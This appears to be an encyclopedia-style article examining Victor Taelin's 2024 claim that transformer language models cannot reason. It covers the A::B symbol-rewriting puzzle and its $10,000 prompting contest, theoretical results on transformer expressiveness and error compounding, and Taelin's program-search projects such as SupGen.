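# Victor Taelin's claim that GPT-4 and similar models cannot reason

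## What Taelin claimed about GPT-4 and reasoning

In early April 2024, the programmer Victor Taelin argued on X (formerly Twitter) that GPT-4 cannot reason. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is a large language model, a program that learns from a huge body of text and then writes text. Taelin thought that GPT-4 and similar models match patterns from their training text and fail on new problems made up of symbols and rules. Taelin's main example was a small puzzle called A::B. Taelin offered $10,000 to anyone who could get a model to solve it reliably, and someone won the money within days.

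Taelin works on programming language design. Taelin's *Higher Order Company*, a company history from 2024, describes two main products: HVM, a runtime (software that executes programs) that applies small rewriting rules to a graph, and Bend, a language for programs that run in parallel on graphics processors. Taelin founded the start-up, Higher Order Company, to develop this style of computing. A::B is a tiny rewriting system, so Taelin was testing language models on a small version of what HVM does. Taelin also had an interest in the outcome. The company history mentions unpublished AI research based on ideas from HVM, and in *Thesis and Future Direction* (2025) Taelin committed the company to building a purely symbolic rival to language models.

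### How a language model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes text in chunks called model tokens, which are often parts of words. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next model token in existing text, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside the network to improve its predictions. GPT-4 and its main rivals in 2024 used the transformer, a neural network design from 2017. A transformer passes the text so far through a fixed number of layers, predicts one more model token, adds it to the text and starts again. The prompt is the text the user supplies, including the question and any instructions or examples. The numbers inside the network don't change while the model answers, so it can draw only on what it learned in training and the text so far.

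A transformer's fixed number of layers limits how much work it can do for any single model token. A model can get around part of this limit with a chain of thought, which is a series of intermediate steps that it writes out and can read back before giving its final answer. Taelin's puzzle prompt asks for a step-by-step solution, and the rules in the *A::B Prompting Challenge*, Taelin's contest page of April 2024, gave the model up to 32,000 model tokens of working space. The claim was therefore about models that could work through a problem in writing before answering.

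Taelin used "GPT" to mean any model with the transformer architecture. The contest page recommended Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and two versions of GPT-4. A success by any of these models counts equally against his claim.

A novel task is one whose rules the model is unlikely to have met in training and must take from the prompt. Novelty is hard to establish because developers rarely publish their training data. In *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, Arkoudas (2023) pointed out that a model that has never seen a problem in its exact form may still have seen an equivalent one in other words. Taelin's standard was informal. Taelin chose the problem for a later challenge, *INVERT A BINARY TREE*, partly because it was not on the internet, as far as Taelin knew, and because humans can solve it.

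The alternative that Taelin favoured is a form of program synthesis, the automatic construction of a program that meets a specification or fits a set of examples. Language models can do this. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which models with 244 million to 137 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) wrote short Python scripts from plain-language instructions. Other methods work without a language model. Michaud, Liao and colleagues trained small neural networks on algorithmic tasks and then converted what the networks had learned into Python code. Their method solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 failed, while GPT-4 solved 30. Taelin's preferred form, program search, enumerates candidate programs and tests them without using a trained network.

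### The post of April 2024

The full text of Taelin's post survives on the page of a play-money prediction market, *Will GPT-5 be able to solve A::B system puzzles consistently*. Taelin titled the post "A simple puzzle GPTs will NEVER solve" and meant it as something to show people when explaining why GPTs will never reach AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can). The prompt, included as an image, gave four rewriting rules, a worked example and a row of seven symbols to reduce. Taelin also kept a copy of the prompt online under the title *GPTs dumb*.

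Taelin described the puzzle as one that "most children should be able to read, learn and solve in a minute", and reported that all existing AIs failed it. Taelin took this as proof that GPTs have "0 reasoning capabilities outside of their training set" and will never develop new science, arguing that if an average 15-year-old beats a system at an intellectual task, there is little reason to expect that system to cure cancer. Taelin warned against spending "7 trillions" on training a GPT that would still fail the puzzle, and suggested looking for new algorithms.

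The post offers little evidence. It doesn't include model names, the number of attempts or a success rate. Taelin did not present it as strong evidence. He wrote "This is not a paper. This is a tweet." on the contest page, in answer to the question of why there was so much fuss.

Readers took the seven-symbol row as the challenge itself, and models could solve it. Taelin then wrote that the row had only been an example, that "my original statement was absolutely wrong", and that GPTs can obviously solve rows of that length. Taelin argued that all the solutions could fit in a prompt, because four possible symbols in each of seven places give only 4⁷ = 16,384 rows. The contest used rows of 12 symbols, and Taelin now applied "never" to rows of 20. Taelin still held that an average child could learn to solve 12 symbols, but for 20 compared the models with "a dedicated human" and with the professional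 human calculators of the Mathematical Tables Project, who multiplied 20-digit numbers with more than 99% accuracy.

Very little of what Taelin wrote about GPT-4 in 2023 and early 2024 can be read outside X, so this section relies on the April 2024 documents for the argument. Apart from A::B, the only example of failure in them is arithmetic. Taelin agreed with an imagined critic's objection that everyone knows GPTs cannot do arithmetic, and elsewhere on the page called A::B far simpler than addition or long division. The two examples support different conclusions. Many textbooks and websites explain addition, so a model that gets long sums wrong must be failing for some reason other than the task's novelty.

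### Similar arguments from the same period

Taelin joined an argument that began as soon as GPT-4 came out. In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck of Microsoft Research gave a talk at MIT called "Sparks of AGI", about a study that gave GPT-4 a series of intelligence tests. Cal Newport later contrasted that talk with ChatGPT's failures at planning. The 2023 essay *GPT-4 Doesn't Figure Things Out, It Already Knows Them* argued that GPT-4 relies heavily on examples from its training data even when a prompt is new. *What can LLMs never do?*, an essay from about the same time as Taelin's post, asked why language models cannot play Conway's Game of Life, which, like A::B, involves applying a few simple rules repeatedly. The essay also conceded that models kept passing tests people had thought were beyond them.

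Arkoudas's paper is the most careful of these. Unlike Taelin, Arkoudas defines reasoning, as making arguments and, above all, justifying them, and focuses on deduction, where the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Arkoudas gave GPT-4 21 simple problems, most of them made up from scratch and the rest altered to make them harder to recognize, and read its explanations as well as its answers. GPT-4 solved none of them. Arkoudas concluded that GPT-4 "is utterly incapable of reasoning", but limited the verdict to that model, whereas Taelin made a prediction about every future transformer. Arkoudas thought it unlikely that a future language model could reason as well as an average engineer, but considered this an empirical question that no one could settle in advance.

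### Four separate claims

Taelin's statements contain four claims:

1. GPTs have no ability to reason outside their training set.
2. GPTs cannot carry out long symbolic work.
3. GPTs will therefore never develop new science or reach AGI.
4. The fault lies in the transformer architecture and not in AI as such, so progress needs new algorithms.

Taelin did not separate these claims, but some could be true while others are false, and each needs to be tested against different evidence. One reliable success can refute a prediction about what GPTs will never do, but failures by 2024 models cannot prove it.

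Claim 1 is about novelty. The textbook *Deep Learning with Python* explains how it could be true. By learning to predict text, a model collects millions of small text-processing programs, which a prompt can apply to a new problem, but the model fails when the problem has no equivalent in its training data. On this account, a model should fail on a short unfamiliar problem as surely as on a long one. Since Taelin wrote "0", a single model that reliably solves a novel task, however short, is enough to refute the claim as worded. The task must be judged novel before the test, because a defender can always find a resemblance to something in the training data afterwards. If the prompt spells out a detailed procedure with many worked examples, much of the thinking is the prompt writer's, so the clearest counterexample would be a success from the rules alone.

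Taelin's concession about seven symbols casts doubt on claim 1. The original prompt contained only the rules and one example, not a table of solutions, so the small number of possible rows doesn't explain a success. A model that solves such rows from that prompt has either applied rules it had just read or seen something very close to A::B in training.

Taelin's second claim was that GPTs "will never be able to perform long symbolic manipulations". Specifically, he wrote that no GPT will ever solve 20-symbol rows without a code interpreter, a tool that lets the model run programs. Such a row takes at most 100 operations. A model could fully understand the rules and still fail, because small error rates add up. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, and errors are independent and never corrected, it gets *n* steps right with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, the chance of completing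 100 steps without a mistake is about 37%, and reaching 90% takes roughly 99.9% per step. So a low score on long rows supports claim 2 without supporting claim 1. A transformer that solved random 20-symbol rows about as reliably as a careful person, with no outside tools, would be evidence against claim 2. The prediction market used nearly this test, requiring rows of at least 20 symbols, the original prompt and no code execution.

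Claim 3 also depends on Taelin's belief that long reasoning processes are necessary for learning new concepts and for proving hard theorems, which often take years of continuous work. In a later note, *Scaling HVM towards an Optimal Theorem Prover*, Taelin argued that competent theorem proving would lead to AGI, since every problem reduces to solving abstract equations. Claim 3 does not follow from claim 2 if a system can make discoveries with short steps and good tools, as people do with pencil and paper. If claim 2 is false, claim 3 loses its main support but could still be true. Direct evidence against claim 3 would be a transformer proving a significant open theorem or making a scientific finding that specialists accept as new. Taelin argued that connecting a GPT to the mathematics program Wolfram Alpha would not count, because Wolfram Alpha only collects solutions that humans have already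 designed. That objection does not apply to a proof that the model finds itself and a computer merely checks. The part of the claim about AGI is harder to test, since people disagree about what the term covers. Taelin described it as the ability to solve new problems.

Claim 4 is about a particular architecture, the transformer, which dates from 2017. Taelin wrote "This is not about AIs", and agreed with the imagined objector who said that AI would solve the puzzle eventually. He argued that the limits of transformers put the problem out of their reach "no matter how much you scale them". If a transformer succeeded because its developers changed only the training, that would count against this claim, because it would show that the earlier failures came from the training. Much also depends on what counts as a GPT. The contest rules allowed modified transformers as long as the model's own forward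 passes (its runs through the layers) produced the whole answer. By that rule, a reasoning model, which is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers, is still a GPT if it is a transformer underneath. The post's call for "new algorithms" is looser, and could be read to include new ways of training the old architecture. On that reading, claim 4 would survive the success of a reasoning model, but it would no longer be a claim about architecture.

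## The A::B puzzle and the $10,000 contest

The A::B puzzle uses four symbols: A#, #A, B# and #B. An instance is a row of these symbols. Whenever two neighbouring symbols have their hash signs facing each other, the solver must rewrite the pair. Under the four rules in Taelin's prompt, a facing pair with the same letter (A# #A or B# #B) disappears. A facing pair with different letters swaps places, so A# #B turns into #B A#, and B# #A turns into #A B#. The solver continues until no hash signs face each other. In the prompt's worked example, B# A# #B #A B# shrinks to B# in three steps. The row that Taelin left for the model to solve takes seven, of which five are swaps and two are deletions. Here is the solution if the solver always rewrites the leftmost facing pair:

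| Step | Rewrite | Row afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | A# B# B# #A B# #A #B |
| 1 | swap B# #A | A# B# #A B# B# #A #B |
| 2 | swap B# #A | A# #A B# B# B# #A #B |
| 3 | delete A# #A | B# B# B# #A #B |
| 4 | swap B# #A | B# B# #A B# #B |
| 5 | swap B# #A | B# #A B# B# #B |
| 6 | swap B# #A | #A B# B# B# #B |
| 7 | delete B# #B | #A B# B# |

### Why the order of steps doesn't matter

A solver can start with any facing pair and get the same answer in the same number of steps. In a facing pair, the left symbol has its hash on the right and the right symbol has its hash on the left. Each symbol has only one hash, so it can't belong to two facing pairs. If a row contains two facing pairs, rewriting one leaves the other untouched, so rewriting both gives the same row in either order. The solver therefore never has to search or backtrack, and the only difficulty is applying the rules many times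 without a mistake.

In effect, A# and B# move right, and #A and #B move left. At each step, one right-moving symbol and one left-moving symbol either pass each other or vanish, and no two symbols meet twice. The longest solutions come from rows like six A# followed by six #B, where every symbol in the first half has to pass every symbol in the second. That takes 6 × 6 = 36 steps for 12 symbols and 10 × 10 = 100 for 20, which are the maximums Taelin gave. Most rows need far fewer steps. Taelin put the average for 12 symbols at 6, and the actual average is about 6.3.

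The solver can also take a shortcut and handle each letter separately, because A symbols and B symbols pass through each other unchanged. For the letter A, the solver treats A# as an opening bracket and #A as a closing bracket, crosses out every matched pair, and then does the same for B. The answer is the leftover symbols that begin with a hash, followed by those that end with one, in their original order within each group. In Taelin's row, A# #A #A reduces to #A, and B# B# B# #B reduces to B# B#, so the answer is #A B# B#, as before.

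With the shortcut, someone can solve a 20-symbol row by reading through it once, even if applying the rules would take 100 steps. Taelin wanted the puzzle to show that GPTs can't keep up a long chain of symbolic work, but the shortcut makes it a weaker test of that than the step counts suggest. Working out the shortcut from the rules alone would arguably be better evidence of reasoning than carrying out all the steps.

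### From seven symbols to twelve

After confusion over the seven-symbol row in the online prompt, Taelin replaced it with a placeholder. The prize was for rows of 12 symbols. He put his concession about rows of seven on the contest page, in answer to the complaint "Moving goalposts?"

The complaint has some force. In his first post, Taelin had told readers to show people the prompt, which contained that row. Length is also a poor measure of difficulty. The posted row takes seven steps, while a random row of seven symbols takes about 2.8 on average. A model that solved it step by step did slightly more rewriting than the average 12-symbol row requires.

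Taelin's defence that a prompt could contain the solution to every seven-symbol row is inconsistent with the contest's limit of 8,000 model tokens per prompt. The 16,384 rows contain nearly 115,000 symbols even without their answers, far too many to fit. With 12 symbols there are 4¹² (almost 17 million) rows, so a table of solutions wouldn't fit either.

A better reason for changing the challenge was that one published row is a bad test. A model can get it right by luck, or because someone has adjusted the prompt until it produces that answer. A success rate over many random rows is much harder to fake. Taelin could have made that change and kept the rows at seven symbols, but he already expected to lose that contest.

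The new challenge was easier in one respect, because entrants could write their own prompts and include as much advice as would fit. Taelin wrote that he had seen some interesting prompting techniques and had chosen 12 symbols "to make a solution possible, in good faith". He answered "Actually not!" when asked whether he was confident that nobody would win.

### The contest rules

Each entrant submitted a prompt of up to 8,000 model tokens and named a model to run it on. The prompt could include instructions, worked examples, academic papers or code. For each test, the evaluator supplied this text as the system prompt (standing instructions read before the user's message), followed by a random 12-symbol row that needed between 0 and 24 steps. The model then had a single reply of up to 32,000 model tokens to work through the problem, check for mistakes and give the answer.

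Taelin accepted any public transformer, but banned fine-tuning (further training on the puzzle), internet access and running code. The ban on running code mattered because a short program solves A::B perfectly. Prompts could include code as long as nothing executed it. One entrant tested a prompt in ChatGPT and learned only after the deadline, from another entrant, that ChatGPT's code interpreter had run something in the background.

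The $10,000 would go to the earliest entry whose prompt solved 45 of 50 rows. Entrants would publish their prompts on April 10, and had until then to post a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the prompt that committed them to its exact text without revealing it. The hash let them prove who was first without giving their ideas to competitors.

A pass mark of 45 out of 50 is a reasonable but inexact test of 90% reliability. A prompt with a true success rate of 85% would pass about 22% of the time, and one with a rate of 80% about 5% of the time. Entrants could submit as many prompts as they liked, which gave them more chances to pass by luck. But a prompt that solved only one row in ten would have virtually no chance of passing, even after many attempts.

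### The results

The entrants started at roughly that level. Smol AI's newsletter summary of the contest, *Anime pfp anon eclipses $10k A::B prompting challenge*, reports that the best models at first solved about 10% of the rows and that the community passed 90% within 48 hours. The models had not changed, so the improvement came from the prompts, and the early failures were poor evidence of the models' limits.

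"The challenge has been beaten," Taelin wrote in a final update to the contest page. He named the winner as Bob, who posts on X as @futuristfrog, and published the winning prompt alongside the evaluator. He didn't describe how the prompt worked or name the model in the update, but commenters on the prediction market *Will GPT-5 be able to solve A::B system puzzles consistently* gave some indication. One user reported a solution with Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's largest model, and another, who had looked at the solution, called it "comically long and verbose for what the problem is".

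Before anyone claimed the prize, Taelin wrote that a winning prompt would not show that GPTs could solve the puzzle in general, because they would still fail on rows of 20 symbols. The contest never tested rows of that length. In his final update, he conceded the contest but did not address his wider claims about reasoning.

Taelin then offered a second prize of $2,500 for the cheapest prompt submitted by the deadline that could solve at least 10 of 12 rows of graded difficulty. It went to a user called choltha, who gave most of the credit to another entrant, aniemerg. The winning run used Claude 3 and cost $2.76, for about 108,000 model tokens of input and 15,000 of output.

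A cheaper entry by a user called ismellpillows didn't win. It solved 11 of 12 rows for $1.85, or about 15 cents each, using gpt-4-0314, the version of GPT-4 from March 2023. Choltha said the evaluation had come after the deadline. Ismellpillows replied that the hash had been there for five days, but didn't contest the award. The entry's score is the contest's most useful evidence of what GPT-4 could do, because it comes from the original model rather than a later rival. But the sample is small, and a score of 11 out of 12 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from just over 60% to nearly 100%.

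Another prompt, by IronChariot, scored only 8 out of 12 when someone else ran it, but three of the four failures happened because the model reached its output limit of 4,096 model tokens before it finished. Only one of the nine completed answers was wrong. Taelin had warned entrants about this problem and counted an unfinished answer as a miss. That is fair in a contest, but some of the misses therefore reflect a product's settings rather than an error in applying the rules.

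### Why the models failed at first

One explanation is that the symbols were hard for a language model to parse. A person sees A# and #A as mirror images and can spot two hash signs facing each other at a glance. A language model receives tokens, whose boundaries may not match those of the symbols. A hash sign might be a separate token or share one with the space before it. In that case, the model has to work out which letter each hash belongs to before it can apply any rule.

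A commenter on the same prediction market tested this idea by renaming the four symbols A, B, C and D and adding a few helpful instructions. GPT-4 made one mistake, in the second step, so its final answer had one B# too many. This single trial changed both the symbols and the instructions, so it can't show which helped. The result from ismellpillows is more persuasive, since that prompt also seems to have replaced the symbols, judging by a comment from choltha, who praised it and described trying "a similar route with replacement of tokens".

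If renaming the symbols were enough to turn failure into success, the original failures would be weak evidence about reasoning, because the rules stay the same whatever the symbols look like. A defender of Taelin could answer that a system that really understood the rules would not depend so much on how they were written. But people depend on notation too (long division is harder in Roman numerals, for example), which weakens this answer.

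Models also applied the rules incorrectly. A commenter, mateon1, spent ten minutes writing a prompt that presented the puzzle as a computer program and asked the model to imitate its output. Two versions of Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, failed with this prompt. They often rewrote A# A#, which no rule covers because the hash signs don't face each other, and sometimes swapped #A B#, where the signs point away from each other. Because these errors occur in single steps, they would make the answer wrong for a short row as easily as for a long one.

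Reshetnikov (2024) posted a similar diagnosis that Claude 3 Opus had generated after several failed attempts. According to Opus's output, it picked out the wrong pairs and carried on without noticing, and checking its work could introduce new errors. A model's explanation of its own mistakes is not reliable evidence about their cause, but one of the suggested remedies, checking that the number of symbols stays even, is sound. Deletions remove two symbols at a time and swaps remove none, so if a row starts with an even number of symbols and the count becomes odd, the model has made a mistake.

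Smol AI's summary attributed the contest's early failures to common gaps in prompting skill. This explains the jump from 10% to 90%, but the choice of model also mattered. Choltha tried repeatedly to reach 10 out of 12 with Claude 3 Sonnet, a smaller and cheaper model than Opus, and never managed it. Sonnet could solve individual rows but made too many mistakes over a full run.

### Children and the help in the prompt

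Some readers objected that children couldn't solve the puzzle either. Taelin replied that schools teach long division, which is harder, in third grade. Others pointed out that people make errors and then fix them. Taelin answered that an entrant could tell the model to review its work. That was true, but the model had to do the review within the same reply.

Nobody in the contest tested children, so the only support for Taelin's claim about them is his own confidence. The claim is plausible for a child who has pencil and paper and some time to practise. It is less plausible for the original post, which allowed most children only a minute. The models couldn't practise, because Taelin had banned training on the puzzle, but they could read thousands of words of instruction. A fair comparison would give children and models the same page of rules and the same opportunity to check their work.

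The winning prompt refutes "never" for rows of 12 symbols. It also rules out the simplest version of the idea that GPTs only repeat what they have stored. There are almost 17 million possible rows, and a prompt of 8,000 model tokens could contain the answers to only a tiny fraction of them. The evaluator chose its 50 rows at random, so the model must have applied a general procedure to rows it had not seen.

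A long prompt can supply the procedure for solving the task by dividing it into very small operations, demonstrating each one and warning against mistakes made in earlier attempts. Whoever writes such a prompt has done the planning and leaves the model to carry it out. Carrying it out accurately is a real ability, and one that Sonnet lacked at the required level, but Taelin's claim was about models that have to work out for themselves how to solve a new problem. The contest also rewarded the best of many prompts, so its result is weak evidence of how an ordinary user would fare. To find out what a model can do unaided, someone has to give it the original prompt and many random rows, as the prediction market required for GPT-5.

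## The argument from architecture and the program-search alternative

Taelin expected GPTs to fail on longer rows, whatever happened in the contest, because of how transformers are built. He made the argument in a few sentences on the contest page in April 2024:

1. Transformers have specific limits, and making them bigger doesn't remove those limits.
2. Because of these limits, GPTs will never carry out long symbolic manipulations.
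3. Learning new concepts and proving hard theorems require long symbolic manipulations.
4. Therefore GPTs will never do either.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but Taelin didn't say what the limits are. He could have meant that no transformer can compute the answer, however it is trained, or that a transformer makes small mistakes, which ruin any long piece of work.

Taelin also denied that Wolfram Alpha, with its human-designed solutions, would help a GPT with new problems. This is a fair point about a library of finished solutions, but it is less convincing about a code interpreter, which contains no solution to A::B until the model writes one. Taelin's prediction about 20-symbol rows made an exception for models with a code interpreter, so he seems to have accepted that they could write such a program. But writing a correct program from four unfamiliar rules is a way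 of solving a new problem, and Taelin later wanted program search to do that job.

### What a transformer can compute

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a single pass has the same number of stages however long the input is. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) summarizes earlier proofs that a transformer that answers immediately can only solve problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve using a number of simple logic gates that grows only polynomially (no faster than some fixed power of the input length). If TC⁰ is as small as most theorists think, such a transformer can't reliably follow a simple machine through a long series of states, or tell whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links. This has not been proved, and according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*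 (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), it is still an open question whether TC⁰ contains every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019), Hahn showed that transformers are strongly limited in handling long strings of nested brackets of two kinds. A::B also has two kinds of bracket, but they don't have to nest, which makes the problem much easier.

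In *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020) designed a tiny transformer that recognizes strings in which each kind of bracket balances but different kinds can overlap freely. With two kinds of bracket, these are exactly the A::B rows that reduce to nothing. The transformer counts openings minus closings for each kind, and accepts the string if no count drops below zero and all end at zero. Finding the leftover symbols in other rows takes only a little more counting and comparing. For example, #A remains if it brings the count for A to a new low. All of this is within TC⁰, so in principle a transformer could solve A::B without writing any intermediate steps.

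The same researchers also trained small transformers on these strings. With two kinds of bracket, the models were perfectly accurate at lengths up to 50, the range they had trained on. At lengths of 101 to 150, accuracy ranged from 3.8% to 93%, depending on how the model kept track of positions. These models trained on the task itself, which Taelin's contest banned, so we can't infer from them what GPT-4 could do from a prompt. But the results show that the architecture doesn't prevent a model from handling this kind of structure in rows of 20 symbols.

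Other tasks fit Taelin's first premise better. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, asked small transformers to combine a long list of rearrangements of five objects into one. Under standard assumptions about TC⁰, a transformer of fixed size that can't use a chain of thought does no better than guessing once the list is long enough, however it was trained. In their experiments, adding layers only raised the length at which accuracy collapsed. But models that could write down the running result after each item solved every length tested, from 8 to 128. When the researchers erased those written results, accuracy fell to chance.

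So the chain of thought matters a great deal, and Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much a transformer gains from chains of different lengths:

| Length of the chain | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| No chain | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Grows with the logarithm of the input length | Slightly more at best |
| Grows in proportion to the input length | Also any problem that a finite-state machine can solve |
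| Grows polynomially with the input length | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The proof shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. For each step of the machine, the transformer writes one token recording the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To read the tape, the transformer adds up the moves so far to get the machine's current position, then retrieves the symbol the machine wrote when it was last there.

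A::B needs only a short chain by these standards. The hardest 20-symbol case takes 100 rewrites. Even if a model copied out the whole row after each one, it would write about 2,000 symbols, well within the contest's limit of 32,000 model tokens.

Merrill and Sabharwal assumed an idealized form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer uses earlier text. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, proved that transformers with the standard form can also carry out any computation, given a long enough chain, but their construction is very slow. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, found a faster one that also works with the rounded 16-bit numbers that real models use. In their design, the transformer's depth and width grow with the logarithm of the length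 of the computation. A transformer of a given size therefore has a limit, but doubling the length of the computation requires only a fixed amount of extra depth and width. This is hard to reconcile with Taelin's "no matter how much you scale them".

Brösamle and Eckstein also trained small transformers to solve Sudokus by systematic trial and error. With an ordinary chain of thought, the models failed once the text became too long, though larger models could handle longer texts. Small models could solve very hard Sudokus if they periodically replaced their earlier reasoning with a summary and continued from it. With summaries, the amount of text a model has to read at once depends on how much it must remember, not on how long it has been working. This matters for Taelin's third premise because he pointed out that hard theorems often take years of continuous work.

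None of this proves that a particular model can reason. Proving that a transformer can do a task shows only that suitable weights exist, and Merrill and Sabharwal, and later Brösamle and Eckstein, warned that training may not find them. But Taelin claimed that success was impossible at any scale. Impossibility proofs, which hold for every training method, support that claim for some tasks if the model has to answer immediately, but his contest allowed a long chain of thought.

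### How small errors add up

The other possibility is that transformers know what to do but make too many mistakes. By the simple formula *pⁿ*, a model with a 90% chance of success overall needs the following accuracy:

| Number of steps | Accuracy needed per step | Errors allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.991 | 1 in 114 |
| 36 (the most for 12 symbols) | 0.997 | 1 in 342 |
| 100 (the most for 20 symbols) | 0.999 | 1 in 950 |

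This argument is older than Taelin's puzzle. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) attributes the familiar version to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who applied it in 2023 to every token a language model writes. It is a good reason to expect trouble on long tasks, but it doesn't imply a permanent limit. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to calculate the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate. When errors are rare, making them ten times rarer allows tasks about ten times as long. For the argument to support "never", Taelin would have to show that the error rate can't fall below some minimum, and he didn't try to.

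The formula also depends on two doubtful assumptions, one of which is that errors are independent. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025), models doing repetitive tasks were almost perfect up to a certain length and then failed much more abruptly than the formula predicts, which suggests that earlier steps affect later ones. For such models, the formula overestimates the chance of success on long tasks.

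The other assumption is that the model can't recover from an error. If a model with 99% accuracy per step corrects nine out of ten of its mistakes, its chance of completing 100 steps correctly rises from 37% to about 90%. Taelin's advice to have the model check its work suggests that he thought it could fix some errors.

Researchers still disagree about how far scaling helps. According to *LEAD* (2026), larger models are more accurate at each step, but this alone doesn't stop errors from compounding, so long tasks have to be broken into parts. That would be a reason to organize the work differently, but it doesn't show that transformers can't do the tasks.

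Taelin's argument depends on the claim that transformers can't compute the answer, because only that would justify "never" and "no matter how much you scale them". The claim about errors is more plausible, but it supports only the weaker conclusion that a given model will be unreliable beyond a certain length. And if errors are the problem, a model that is unreliable at long symbolic work could still prove new theorems. Suppose it produces a correct proof only once in 100 attempts. If a computer can check each attempt, the model will need about 100 tries on average, and the failures will waste only time and money.

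### Taelin's program search

On the contest page, Taelin said little about what should replace GPTs, beyond a favourable mention of new architectures that make transformers "less rigid". About four months later, in August 2024, his *Accelerating Discrete Program Search with SUP Nodes* described a detailed alternative, a program search that works from examples of inputs and outputs. Taelin acknowledged that the basic method, trying one small program after another until one fits all the examples, is "dumb, exponential and computationally prohibitive". He proposed sharing work between candidate programs so that the search would need far less computation.

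The demonstration searches for functions that turn one string of bits into another. Programs in its small language combine five operations: write a 0, write a 1, read the next bit and choose between two branches, run the whole program again on the rest of the input, or return the rest of the input unchanged. A program that flips every bit, for example, reads a bit, writes the opposite one and repeats.

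Taelin's program search uses superposition (SUP) nodes, a feature of the model of computation behind HVM and Bend. A SUP node holds two alternatives in one place, and each alternative can contain further SUP nodes, so a single expression can represent an enormous number of programs. HVM runs them all on the input together and does separate work only where they differ, whereas a normal search would run each candidate separately.

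If the correct output starts with 1, every program that starts by writing a 0 is wrong, whatever it does next. A normal search has to reject these programs one at a time, but with SUP nodes they share the same first operation, so HVM can reject the whole group after a single comparison. Another routine then goes through the remaining programs and returns one that passed.

Taelin's main test was to find a function that reads bits in pairs and writes 10 if the two bits differ and 01 if they are the same. The search had two examples, each with ten bits of input and ten of output. Taelin reported that a Haskell version took about 2.8 seconds to find the function and HVM took 0.0085 seconds, about 330 times faster.

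Taelin published the Haskell code and asked whether he was doing something wrong. One reader replied with a faster version and pointed out a possible minor bug. Another reader suggested that existing Haskell techniques already did much of what SUP nodes do and would make a fairer comparison. So some of the 330-fold difference may come from a slow Haskell program.

Whether the advantage grows with program size is more important. Each extra either-or choice doubles the number of candidates, so a search that is always 330 times faster can handle only about eight more choices in the same time. Taelin claimed a much larger gain, saying that searches that would need trillions of basic operations now took less than a million, but he gave timings for only one function. A reader suggested a harder test based on game strategies, in which the input grows exponentially with the number of rounds, and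 predicted that the search would either fit only the given examples or "take forever". Taelin liked the idea and said he would try it later.

The demonstration also doesn't address the problem Taelin had set for GPTs, which was to apply the given rules of A::B. Program search has to discover rules from examples. It could be very good at that without being able to read a prompt in English, which GPT-4 does easily.

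### SupGen and its critics

In January 2025 Taelin released a video of SupGen, a more advanced program that searches for programs and mathematical proofs. It can do both because it uses a language in which a theorem is a type (a description of what a program must produce) and any program of that type is a proof of the theorem.

Users of Lean, a programming language for writing and checking proofs, discussed the video on their forum. Rute (2025), in *SupGen*, thought that symbolic AI deserved more credit than it gets, but expected SupGen to be of limited use alone because it could not pick out relevant theorems from a large library. Proving everything from basic definitions is unrealistic, since proofs can become more than exponentially longer without intermediate results. Rute noted that other symbolic provers have the same problem, and that the usual solution is to choose the theorems with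 machine learning. Abdalrhman Mohamed, who works on one of those provers, added that any automatic prover performs poorly if it has too many useless theorems to try.

Taelin replied on January 23 under the name Victor Maia. He said that SupGen could include a whole library as one superposition, and that HVM would efficiently discard every branch whose types didn't fit. This only partly answers the objection, because checking types eliminates theorems that can't be applied at a given point, but not the many that can be applied and don't help complete the proof.

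Rute also questioned how new SupGen was, comparing it to a Lean project called Canonical. Canonical's developer, Chase Norman, agreed that the two projects seemed to be the same at a high level. Taelin accepted the similarity but expected SupGen to be much faster. He said it already beat the best existing tools for finding programs from examples, although he had compared it only with tools that don't use language models. He believed a later version that could learn its own library would outperform language models too. He said SupGen handled only simple forms of recursion and found only linear programs, which can't freely reuse a value. Rute knew of no technical paper with benchmarks, and Taelin asked people not to quote his speed claims until there was one.

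LightMachine presented SupGen to a mostly enthusiastic audience in a *Show HN* post on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. One commenter said its main attraction was sharing work across a large search, but added that Taelin had recently had trouble running the system on graphics processors and seemed to be planning a cluster of Mac Minis instead. Another posted a summary and a list of the video's chapters, with search times of 0.06 and 4.5 seconds. The list calls the Riemann hypothesis the "Ruma Hypothesis", which suggests it came from an automatic transcript, so it is weak evidence of SupGen's speed.

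### Combining search with neural networks

François Chollet and Mike Knoop, who run a prize for solving the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles, reached a conclusion similar to Taelin's. In *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (October 2024), they argued that language models rely on memorized programs. Like Taelin, they wanted to use program search, but they thought the number of possible programs grows too quickly for search alone, so they proposed using neural networks to guess which ones are worth trying. They compared this to chess, where a player's intuition suggests a few good moves and calculation then tests them.

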